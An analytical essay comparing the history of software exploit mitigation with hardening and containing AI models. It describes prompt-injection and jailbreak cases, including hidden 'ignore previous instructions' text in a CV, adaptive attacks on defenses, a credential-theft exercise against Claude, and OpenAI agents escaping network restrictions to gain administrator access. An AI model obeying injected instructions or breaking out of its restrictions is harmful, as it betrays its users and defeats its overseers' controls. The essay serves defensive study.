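# Hardening AI models or containing them: what the history of software exploit mitigation predicts

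## The question and the terms it needs

Exploit mitigation is the part of software security that makes programming mistakes harder to attack, on the assumption that some mistakes will always remain. It developed alongside work on finding and removing the mistakes themselves, and work on limiting the damage a program can do once an attacker controls it. Companies that build AI models now divide their effort similarly, between training a model to resist manipulation and behave well, and restricting from outside what the model can reach and do when that training fails.

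Anthropic's May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an AI system into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Anthropic says training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every new permission. A year earlier, the company would have rejected giving its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access was routine by the time of the article.

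Developers can harden a model and contain it at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. For the rest, a separate check looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transmission. But staff and computing time are limited, and the two kinds of defense fail in different ways, so the question is where additional effort would do the most good. Software security has about fifty years of experience with a question that looks much the same, though it may not be the same question.

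### A write to slot 101

A bug is a mistake in a program's code. The average professional codebase has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, according to an estimate cited in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025), which compares the safety training of AI models with the history of cybersecurity. Many bugs cause nothing worse than a wrong total or a frozen screen. Security researchers call a bug a vulnerability when an attacker could use it, and a large share of serious vulnerabilities involve memory.

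Williams-King and colleagues illustrate the problem with a few lines of code. A program sets aside a buffer, a strip of memory with room for 100 values, and stores an unrelated number, 5, right after it. The program then writes the value 7 to slot 101, which is past the end of the buffer. C and C++ do not check for this, so the 7 overwrites the 5, although no line of the program assigns that number a new value.

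This is memory corruption, a fault that lets input overwrite or misread a program's memory. In the example, the programmer supplied the stray value, but the fault becomes dangerous when a stranger can supply it. If the program copies in data from the network without checking its length, the sender decides what goes into slot 101 and the slots after it.

Those later slots can hold the address at which the program resumes after a function finishes. The processor stores this address near the function's own buffers when the program calls the function. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a 2026 course page, treats this closeness as the whole vulnerability. Input that runs past the end of a buffer can replace the address, and the processor then continues from wherever the new value points.

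The von Neumann architecture, an old design that most computers still use, makes this worse because it keeps code and data in the same memory. An instruction and a customer's name are both stored as bytes, and the basic design has no label to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore send input that contains valid instructions and steer the processor into running them.

An exploit is input built to turn a bug into control over a program or access to its data. Building one can be hard, even after a vulnerability is found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a vulnerability only a potential weakness. For example, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. The underlying bug dates from 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 turned it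 into a vulnerability. An attacker can use it to write a few bytes where they do not belong and crash the program, but the team thought a working exploit would be hard to build.

### What defenders can do about it

The simplest response is to find the bug and fix it, but a correct fix removes only that bug.

A more ambitious approach is to remove a whole bug class, meaning all bugs that share one cause, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Memory-safe languages do this for memory corruption. Some check each write as the program runs, so that the write to slot 101 produces an error instead of a changed number. Others, such as Rust, reject most code of this kind before it runs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) and the FBI have urged manufacturers to eliminate entire classes of vulnerabilities during product design.

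A mitigation leaves the bug in place and makes it harder to exploit. For example, a processor can block instructions from running in any region of memory marked as data. The faulty buffer remains and an attacker can still overwrite the return address, but instructions sent as input no longer run. Official usage is looser. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive "mitigation" for this class of bug, which blurs the difference between removing a bug and making it harder to exploit. The comparison with AI depends on that difference, so the narrow sense is better here.

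Mitigations also differ in how they protect. A hard barrier rules an action out, as long as it is implemented correctly. Friction protects by making an attack slow, costly or unreliable. The idea of friction dates back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, from which security engineers still take many of their design rules. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, the paper describes the "work factor", the amount of work an attacker must do to defeat a defense, as a principle that applies only imperfectly to computers.

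Carlini and colleagues suspect that friction is losing value, because a language model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to hold up better, and name two: refusing to run data as code, and placing an operating system's core at a random location in memory. The first does stop attackers from running data as code, but they can still steer the program through instructions it already contains. The second depends on keeping the location secret, and the same article describes Mythos Preview using one vulnerability to find the core and another to act on that knowledge. Random placement therefore looks closer to friction than the label "hard barrier" suggests. Deciding which defenses are barriers takes some care, even for experts.

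The remaining response is containment, which limits what a program can reach or do and enforces those limits from outside the program. The defender accepts that an attacker may gain control of the program and tries to make that control of little use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, explains that much of the vocabulary carries over directly to AI. A reference monitor is the component that checks every request against a policy before allowing it. On an Android phone, for example, the operating system keeps one app from reading files that belong to another. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security to hold, including the operating system, the isolation mechanism and the reference monitor. An error in any of these can undo the containment,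 so designers try to keep the base small.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it along with complete mediation, the rule that every access to every object must be checked. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web page of extracts from their paper, describes complete mediation as the core of access control today.

### Agents and the people who attack them

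A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks through tools such as a browser, email or a shell (the program through which people type commands to a computer). An agent that goes wrong may already have sent a message or deleted files, whereas a chat model would only have produced bad text. Least privilege applies even to everyday agent tasks. For example, OpenAI advises people who have its browser agent research a vacation to keep it logged out of their accounts unless the task requires a login.

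Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, and David C points out that the same confusion underlies buffer overflows. But engineers can mark regions of memory by purpose and enforce the marking, whereas a language model has a single stream of tokens with no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce.

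Real injections have become less crude than the CV. OpenAI reproduces one from 2025 that reads like a colleague's email about a company restructuring, with a to-do list and an assurance that the assistant has authorization to proceed. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. OpenAI notes that its browser agent can also encounter such text in calendar invites, shared documents, forum posts and arbitrary web pages.

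A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some very simple jailbreaks have worked, such as putting the request in another language. Jailbreaks and prompt injections share techniques, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats them as fundamentally different problems because the adversary is different. The adversary in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection comes from a third party and the user is usually the victim.

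That gives two sources of harm, a malicious user and an outside attacker. Anthropic adds a third, the model's own misbehavior, in which an agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from OpenAI, whose agents got around their network restrictions, compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This happened during internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards switched off. The agents were pursuing the evaluation's tasks, and no outsider was directing them. A video decoder with a faulty buffer doesn't pose this third risk, because it doesn't search for ways around obstacles.

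The sources can also combine. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, as an exercise, tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The plan was an outsider's, but the request came from a legitimate user, so the model had few signs of an attack to detect. A model-level defense has to judge the purpose of a request, whereas a reference monitor can block the transmission regardless of who wanted it, provided that someone has written a policy forbidding it.

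How well these defenses appear to work depends heavily on the attacker used to test them. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defense, attackers who know that one exists, and attackers who know its exact rule and can optimize against it. The experiments cover only the unaware attacker, and the paper states that it does not claim robustness against the fully informed one.

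Such candor is useful because the gap can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Models have improved since, and by the fall of 2026, attacks from a public contest among human testers worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues still got even the most robust models they tested to follow planted instructions, using a swarm of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for attacks. They had turned off the protections outside the Gemini models, and the planted instructions called for harmless actions, so their result concerns the resistance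 of the models alone, not of a finished product.

### Fixing or mitigating

Model-level defenses are training, prompts or learned classifiers that change how likely a model is to behave badly. "Hardening" is a reasonable name for this work, but it doesn't specify which part of the history of software exploit mitigation the work resembles.

OpenAI hardens Atlas, its browser agent, much as a software company handles bug reports. It runs automated attackers against Atlas and, when they discover a new class of successful attack, trains an updated model to resist it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Williams-King and colleagues also see jailbreak fixes as patching, and they criticize the approach because developers address the specific mechanism of each jailbreak while many similar ones may remain. They note that the phrase "Ignore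 all previous instructions" got past the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

Such training can equally look like mitigation. On this view, the weakness is that the model reads instructions and data in one stream, and training cannot change that. David C describes training a model to put instructions ahead of data as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and warns readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's hope that its cycle of attack and retraining can "materially reduce real-world risk", wording that also suggests mitigation.

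What the history predicts depends on whether retraining is more like patching or mitigation. If it resembles patching, the useful precedent is how many bugs there were and whether people ever began to run out of bugs to find. If it resembles mitigation, the number of attacks found so far is not very informative, and the useful precedent is how much harder each defense made attacks and how long that lasted.

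The distinction between a fix and a mitigation also affects how we read present evidence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. An attack success rate above 90% comes close to refuting the claim that a defense is a fix. If the defense is offered as a mitigation, the most important figure is the resources an attack requires, which the success rate doesn't measure.

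Neither comparison fits perfectly. A patched program blocks the old exploit every time, and a processor that prevents data from running as code is just as consistent. Training does not make a model this reliable. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had a hundred adaptive attempts.

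## Finding and fixing bugs one at a time, 1972 to 2006

In 1972 a panel of experts advising the US Air Force concluded that finding and patching flaws would not make its computers secure. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, but no available system could keep them safely apart. The Air Force therefore ran separate computers for separate levels of secrecy and cleared staff for information they never used. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), put the cost of such workarounds at about $100 million a year.

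The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. Commercial operating systems had security controls, but their designers had assumed violations would be accidental.

Some organizations already had "tiger teams" try to break into their systems, then fixed whatever flaws the teams found. Anderson objected that the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and that even if a team found nothing, the system might not be secure. The second objection was still hypothetical in 1972, because every known tiger team had broken in. More fundamentally, no one had a precise model of what a secure system should do, so no one could tell when the repairs were finished.

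The panel estimated what different remedies would cost the Air Force for each type of system, and what it would then cost an attacker to break in:

| Remedy | Cost of the remedy | Cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to 250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | Attack blocked |

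By these figures, half a million dollars of repairs would raise the attacker's costs by $5,000. A real case supported the panel's pessimism. After a successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of one large system made over 250 changes to its operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. No real case supported the bottom row of the table, because nobody had built a system of that kind.

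The panel proposed a reference monitor that met three requirements: programs must be unable to tamper with it, the system must invoke it for every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. By contrast, GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and most of it ran with the hardware's memory protection suspended. With a small monitor, the rest of the system could still have bugs without letting one user reach another's secrets. In present terms, the panel responded to an endless supply of bugs by proposing containment with a small trusted computing base.

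### The Multics evaluation

The best existing candidate for such a system was Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell, which had security among its original goals. Honeywell at first declined an Air Force proposal to improve it, saying it was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it wasn't. They published their evaluation in 1974 and reprinted it with a retrospective in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002).

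They aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, using less than half of one person's time, and they succeeded in all three. They conservatively estimated that the successful attacks took a total of 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Engineers had introduced the hardware flaw while modifying the machine at MIT, and then made the same modification at every other site.

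Karger and Schell also planted a harmless change in the software at the development site to see whether Honeywell would distribute it. Honeywell did, and a copy reached the Pentagon. The published evaluation contained a hint about the change, but nobody found it for about another year. A real attacker could make such a "trap door" respond only to a secret key, which a tiger team would be very unlikely to guess.

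Even so, they judged Multics significantly better than its competitors. Looking back in 2002, they found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems, although overflows had by then become one of the most common ways into other systems. Multics programmers mostly wrote in PL/I, a language that required a maximum length for every string of text and cut off anything longer. The hardware blocked data from running as code. The system also laid out memory so that an overflow tended to run into unused space and away from the return address. These protections, which Multics had in the early 1970s, did not make overflows impossible, but together they did more than patching could have done.

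The evaluation recommended rebuilding Multics around a "security kernel", the software that would implement the reference monitor. Work began, but the Air Force ended it in 1976.

### The Orange Book

The Defense Department then shifted from paying for the development of secure systems to publishing criteria and grading the products that computer companies were selling anyway. It published the criteria in 1983, and they became known as the Orange Book because of their orange cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is an insider's history by Steven Lipner, who had served on the 1972 panel.

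The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decided who could read it. The B classes added labels such as Secret and Top Secret, which the system enforced even against the file's owner, and the higher B classes also required a more orderly internal structure. For A1, the vendor had to formally verify the design, by mathematical argument from a model of security, but the proof did not have to cover the source code, which could still contain mistakes. An early draft included a higher class that extended the proof to the source code, but the final version only discussed it in a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1.

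Companies were expected to enter the criteria's rating scale at C2 and work their way up, but most didn't. Lipner counts 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were at B2 or higher, and four of those were at A1. Digital Equipment canceled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and gave it away to a security consultancy.

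Demand was weak partly because commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels. Military users had trouble with them too. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military messages, a system based on the labels was almost unusable. Making such a system practical required exceptions for trusted programs, which weakened the mathematical case for its security. The criteria were also becoming outdated. In his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, another participant, recalls that the classes addressed standalone computers, and by the 1990s customers were connecting theirs to networks.

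People who had worked on the same program drew different lessons from it. Karger and Schell argued that the technology worked and that vendors had ignored it. Vendors blamed customers for not paying for security, and customers replied that no one had offered it in a mainstream product. Lipner thinks the labels and their formal models were a dead end, and that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built software. He adds that when independent researchers began demonstrating holes in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. That is strong evidence against the lower grades, which most evaluated products held, but it is little evidence about A1, which hardly anyone bought.

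### The return to bug fixing

Meanwhile, attackers were breaking into computers through ordinary programming mistakes. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. The Morris worm spread through a buffer overflow in a service that reported who was logged in, a debugging feature in a mail program, and easily guessed passwords. By a common estimate, it infected 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the network. Administrators had to correct the faulty programs on their own machines, and the Pentagon's research agency funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future incidents.

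Programmers could also look for mistakes before anyone attacked. In 1996, the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, began reading through its source code file by file. They corrected errors without waiting for proof that someone could exploit them, and when they found a new kind of error, they searched the rest of the code for it. According to *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of OpenBSD by Ozment and Schechter, the developers repaired numerous vulnerabilities this way before version 2.2 without reporting them.

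Microsoft took on similar work on a far larger scale. In January 2002, after a year of damaging worms, Bill Gates told employees in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. The company stopped most new work on Windows for weeks while its engineers took security training and reviewed old code. It later made this a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner created. Teams had to consider likely attacks while designing a product, run automated checks on the code, test it with malformed input and pass a security review before release.

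This approach addressed part of the 1972 objection, because it was meant to prevent mistakes as well as find them, but it could not show that none were left. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a buffer overflow in Windows. Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released after the big review, had the same flaw.

### Do bugs run out?

Finding and fixing bugs is most useful if each fix leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, tested that assumption in 2004. His paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* begins with a researcher who has just discovered a vulnerability and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a patch but also shows attackers where to look, and many machines stay unpatched for months. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the same hole independently.

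Let *p* be the chance of that rediscovery, *A* the damage from secret attacks before the hole becomes public, and *B* the damage from attacks after publication. Reporting the hole leads to damage *B*, and keeping quiet leads to expected damage of *p*(*A* + *B*). Reporting therefore does less damage only if *p*(*A* + *B*) is greater than *B*. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, *p* has to be above 80%.

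To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people discover vulnerabilities in random order. The chance that someone rediscovers a given vulnerability is then at most the share of all vulnerabilities that are ever found. The trend in discoveries gives some indication of the total. In his simplest model, a program starts with *N* vulnerabilities, and people discover them at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered. The rate at time *t* is then *Nbe*<sup>−*bt*</sup>, where *b* measures how quickly people find them. If reports tail off, one can estimate *N* by fitting this curve to them. If reports keep coming at a steady rate, the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, and two people are very unlikely to find the same one.

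Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities. He found no convincing decline in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did decline for a fourth system, Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could have explained it. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate, and that there was therefore no reason to believe that disclosing vulnerabilities reduced the total cost of intrusions. The data do not show that the rate was constant, however, because noise can hide a slow decline.

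Critics questioned Rescorla's assumption that bugs are found in random order. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, pointed out that some kinds of bug are discovered in clusters, because a report of one prompts researchers to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. If attackers and defenders look for the same kinds of bug at the same time, they will find the same holes more often than the model predicts, which strengthens the case for fixing them. Rescorla had acknowledged that the random-order assumption was unfavorable to bug finding. In an email exchange with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security objected that the real benefit came when the security community learned from its mistakes and found conclusive solutions to well-defined problems. A count of the bugs remaining in an old release would not measure that benefit.

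Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, doubted the data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had worked hard on security. If even its bugs showed no sign of running out, those of other systems presumably wouldn't either. They combined OpenBSD's own records with four public databases, then went through old versions of the source code by hand to work out when each vulnerability entered the system and when it was fixed. Their data covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998.

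Ozment and Schechter found 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 87 of which were already present in version 2.3. They report strong statistical evidence that the rate of discovery of these older vulnerabilities fell. Developers repaired 51 of the 87 in roughly the first three years of the study and 21 in the last three. But the decline was slow. The median lifetime of an old vulnerability was at least 2.6 years from the start of the study, even though OpenBSD's developers had already audited the code.

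These results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla could not exclude a constant rate in three systems. Ozment and Schechter dated vulnerabilities more carefully and found a slow decline in a fourth system, whose developers were unusually devoted to finding bugs. Their result shows that depletion is possible, but not that it was happening in Windows or Solaris. They also counted some bundles of fixes as single vulnerabilities, which may make depletion look faster than it was.

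Neither study could measure how much effort people put into finding bugs. Reports might fall because few bugs remain or because researchers have lost interest, and they might hold steady because more researchers are searching for fewer remaining bugs. AI systems that search for bugs have since made this problem worse, because they can greatly increase the search effort in a short time.

Later evidence supports the slow decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. OpenBSD and Firefox both became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

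### Planning for the bugs that remain

A slow decline is useful, but it leaves attackers many vulnerabilities to exploit in the meantime. New code also introduces more. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities arrived in code that developers had added or changed after the starting version. Much of the old code also remained, with at least 61% of the lines in the final version unchanged from the first.

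Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one working hole, while defenders have to find them all, as the Cambridge University researcher Ross Anderson had argued before the depletion dispute began. If a program has 1,000 equally hard-to-find holes and its developers fix 900, an attacker who has independently found ten of the original 1,000 still has about a 65% chance that at least one works. Related research, which Rescorla also cites, suggested that the returns from testing a large system diminish quickly once the obvious bugs are gone.

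Besides auditing their code, OpenBSD's developers added tools that guard the stack, the region of memory that holds return addresses, and randomized how the system allocates memory. Both measures can make a vulnerability less serious even if no one has found it. Ozment and Schechter left these improvements out of their analysis because they had no unbiased way to judge severity. They warned that counting vulnerabilities would therefore probably understate how much more secure the system had become.

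## Making bugs harder to exploit, 1997 to 2026

The four most important mitigations have been stack canaries, address randomization (both used in OpenBSD), non-executable memory and control-flow integrity. All four are meant to stop an attacker from hijacking a program by overwriting an address. Each depends on something the attacker cannot do or does not know, and attackers usually got past it by finding a way to do it or learning the missing information.

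### Stack canaries

In 1998 Crispin Cowan and colleagues presented StackGuard, a change to the compiler (the tool that turns source code into processor instructions). StackGuard places an extra value, called a canary or cookie, between the buffers and the return address. Just before the function finishes, the program checks the canary and stops if it has changed.

A canary works if the attacker has to overwrite it to reach the return address and does not know its value. Guessing the value is impractical on a modern system. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a canary has up to 56 random bits, according to *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020). But some bugs let an attacker choose where to write, and the attacker can then change the return address without touching the canary. Other bugs reveal the contents of memory, including the canary. Programs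 also store addresses of functions they will call later, and canaries do not protect those.

The same 2020 paper shows that the randomness can also fail in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that often run on someone else's hardware. A malicious host can control a virtual machine's sources of randomness and so make its canaries predictable.

Despite these gaps, canaries came into wide use. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey of attacks and defenses by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, reported that canaries slowed programs by less than 1% and found no compatibility problems.

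A widely used defense can still be missing where it is needed. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited, without human help, a 17-year-old overflow in the file server of FreeBSD, another free operating system. FreeBSD's developers had used a compiler setting that adds canaries only to functions with character buffers. The programmer had declared the overflowed buffer as an array of integers, so the function had no canary. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the bug unexploitable from the source code alone.

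### Non-executable memory

An attacker who changes the return address also needs useful code at the new address. Early attackers included that code in their input. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a change to Linux that stopped the processor from running instructions on the stack. Later systems applied a broader rule that a program can write to a block of memory or run code from it, but not both. Enforcing this rule slowed programs at first, because common processors had no way to mark individual blocks as non-executable. Once manufacturers added one, the slowdown became negligible.

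The rule only stops attacks that bring their own code. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) also credits Solar Designer with the way around it, which is to point the return address at a function already in memory. The standard C library is an attractive target because every Unix program loads it and it includes functions that run system commands.

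In 2007 Hovav Shacham generalized the idea with return-oriented programming. The attacker picks short fragments of existing code, each ending in a return instruction, and makes the processor run them in sequence to carry out a task the program's developers never wrote. Szekeres and colleagues report that a large library usually contains enough fragments for any computation, and that researchers had automated assembling them.

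The rule mostly held. The main exception was software such as web browsers, which have to write code and then run it because they translate JavaScript into machine code while a page is open. Elsewhere, attackers could no longer run their own input, but they could often achieve the same result using code already in the victim's program. A processor cannot just block that code, because the program needs it.

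### Address randomization

An attacker has to know where existing code is to reuse it. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places the main regions of a program's memory at random locations. The PaX project published a version for Linux in 2001. ASLR works only if attackers cannot discover the layout and cannot make enough guesses to find it by chance.

The number of guesses depends on how many bits of the location are unknown. With *n* unknown bits there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely positions. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try each position once, and the average number of guesses is

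(1 + 2 + … + 2<sup>*n*</sup>) / 2<sup>*n*</sup> = (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1) / 2, or roughly 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

If the memory layout stays fixed, an attacker needs an average of about 32,768 guesses to find it with 16 random bits, and about 134 million with 28. If the system chooses a new layout after every guess, past failures no longer narrow the search, and the average rises to 2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* random bits. Changing the layout therefore only doubles the average number of guesses, the same as adding one random bit.

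Shacham and colleagues tested PaX on a 32-bit machine running the Apache web server, to which they added an overflow modeled on a real one in an Oracle product. PaX randomized only 16 bits of the C library's address. Each wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, but Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810. The team concluded that the only benefit of this kind of randomization on 32-bit machines was to slow worms slightly.

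A critic on the Dailydave mailing list objected that the conditions were unrealistically favorable. The attacking machine was on the same local network, Apache allowed 150 simultaneous connections, and a feature of Apache's stack spared the attackers from guessing another 24 random bits. The objections about speed do not change the conclusion much, since an attack a hundred times slower would still finish in about six hours. The objection about the stack matters more, and Shacham and colleagues acknowledge that traditional attacks of this type would have faced 25 or 40 unknown bits, depending on whether the attacker could guess the two locations separately.

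As a countermeasure, a program could shut the server down after repeated crashes, but Shacham and colleagues thought this would mainly give attackers an easy way to take a website offline. If the program tolerated some crashes, a patient attacker could stay just below the limit.

They were more hopeful about 64-bit machines, where they expected at least 40 bits to be available. At the pace of the Apache test, guessing 28 bits would take about ten days and 40 bits about 115 years. Actual systems often use fewer bits than they could. *Oreo* (2024), a paper on protecting ASLR from attacks on the processor, gives Linux's defaults as 28 bits for ordinary programs but only 9 for the kernel. Nine bits allow just 512 positions, so the risk that a wrong guess crashes the machine protects the kernel more than the number of positions does. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 16 bits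 for libraries on macOS.

None of this arithmetic applies if the attacker learns one address. ASLR usually shifts a whole region of memory by one random amount. An attacker who knows where one function ended up can subtract its usual position to get the shift, then calculate the location of everything else in the region. The next attempt needs only one guess, whether the system started with 16 random bits or 40. Changing the layout frequently does help here, because leaked addresses go out of date.

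Leaks turned out to be common. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that each combined a leaked address with code reuse to defeat both ASLR and non-executable memory. Five of the six targeted software that runs scripts supplied by others, such as a browser or Adobe Flash. The attacker's script, running on the victim's machine, could read the leaked address and adjust the attack. An attacker targeting a remote server had to get the address back over the network, which had traditionally been much harder.

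### Control-flow integrity

In 2005 Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed control-flow integrity, which, unlike canaries and ASLR, does not rely on a secret. Before the program runs, an analysis lists the legitimate destinations of each jump, call and return. As the program runs, it checks every destination it reads from memory against that list. If an attacker has overwritten an address with a destination that is not allowed, the program stops before using it.

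The scheme requires non-executable memory and unalterable code, since an attacker who could change the code could also remove the checks. It also assumes that a harmful attack must leave the program's legitimate paths, but attackers found two ways to do harm without leaving them.

An attacker can choose a wrong destination that is still on the list of allowed ones. A function may have hundreds of callers, and the analysis has to allow a return to any of them, although only one is correct at a given moment. The original implementation was even looser for calls. It gave the same label to every function that the program could call through a stored address, so an attacker could substitute one such function for another. A shadow stack protects returns by keeping a second copy of each return address and comparing the two, but it does not protect calls.

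The other way is to change ordinary data instead of addresses. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. If an overflow changes it from false to true, the program gives the user access they shouldn't have, but it does so by following a path its developers intended, so a check on destinations doesn't detect the attack.

### Why stronger defenses went unused

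By 2013 researchers had built much stronger defenses than the ones in general use. Two systems, SoftBound and CETS, together enforced memory safety in existing C programs. They recorded the limits and lifetime of the memory that each pointer (a stored address) could refer to, and checked both whenever the program used the pointer. Their developers proved that these checks caught every memory safety error, but the checks also more than doubled the programs' running time.

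Szekeres and colleagues collected figures for the main approaches:

| Defense | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In wide use in 2013 | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes | Reuse of existing code |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | Writes that skip the canary |
| ASLR as usually deployed | 0% | 0% | Yes | Leaked addresses |
| ASLR for the whole program, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | No | Leaked addresses |
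| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Stored function addresses |
| Write integrity testing | 10% | 25% | No | Use of freed memory, bad reads |
| Control-flow integrity with shadow stack | 21% | 56% | No | Imprecise lists of destinations |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No | None listed |

The figures come from the developers of each defense, who used different machines and test programs, so small differences mean little. But every defense in wide use slowed programs very little. Szekeres and colleagues estimate that a slowdown above roughly 10% generally prevented adoption, and a Microsoft contest for new defenses set the limit at 5%. Even the 10% slowdown from randomizing a whole program was too much for most Linux distributions, which randomized the libraries and left the main program at a fixed address.

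Compatibility was a larger problem than speed for write integrity testing. This defense limited each write to the objects that an analysis showed it could legitimately reach, which blocked most attacks and slowed programs by 10% on average. But when a protected program used an ordinary library, the library did not keep the records that the checks needed, so the checks could stop a program that was working correctly. The analysis also had to cover the whole program at once, whereas real programs share libraries that different people compile separately. Few companies will accept crashes in normal use to prevent an attack that may never come.

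Incomplete protection was another obstacle. A defense that slows every program and still lets some attackers in is hard to justify to the people paying for the computers. Full memory safety came closest to blocking every attack, but it also slowed programs the most.

The mitigations that became standard were therefore the ones that slowed programs little, and their record is weak evidence of how well the best available designs would have worked. The slowdown from a mitigation can also shrink over time. Intel has since built a shadow stack and checks on jump destinations into its processors, and control-flow integrity is now in practical use.

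### Fragile assumptions

The four histories are similar enough to raise the question of whether anyone could have predicted the failures. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert try to answer this question systematically in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026). They call a defense fragile if it is liable to fail when its assumptions do not fully hold. These assumptions may concern the attacker, the system the defense runs on, or the other defenses and components around it. They focus more on flawed designs than on coding mistakes.

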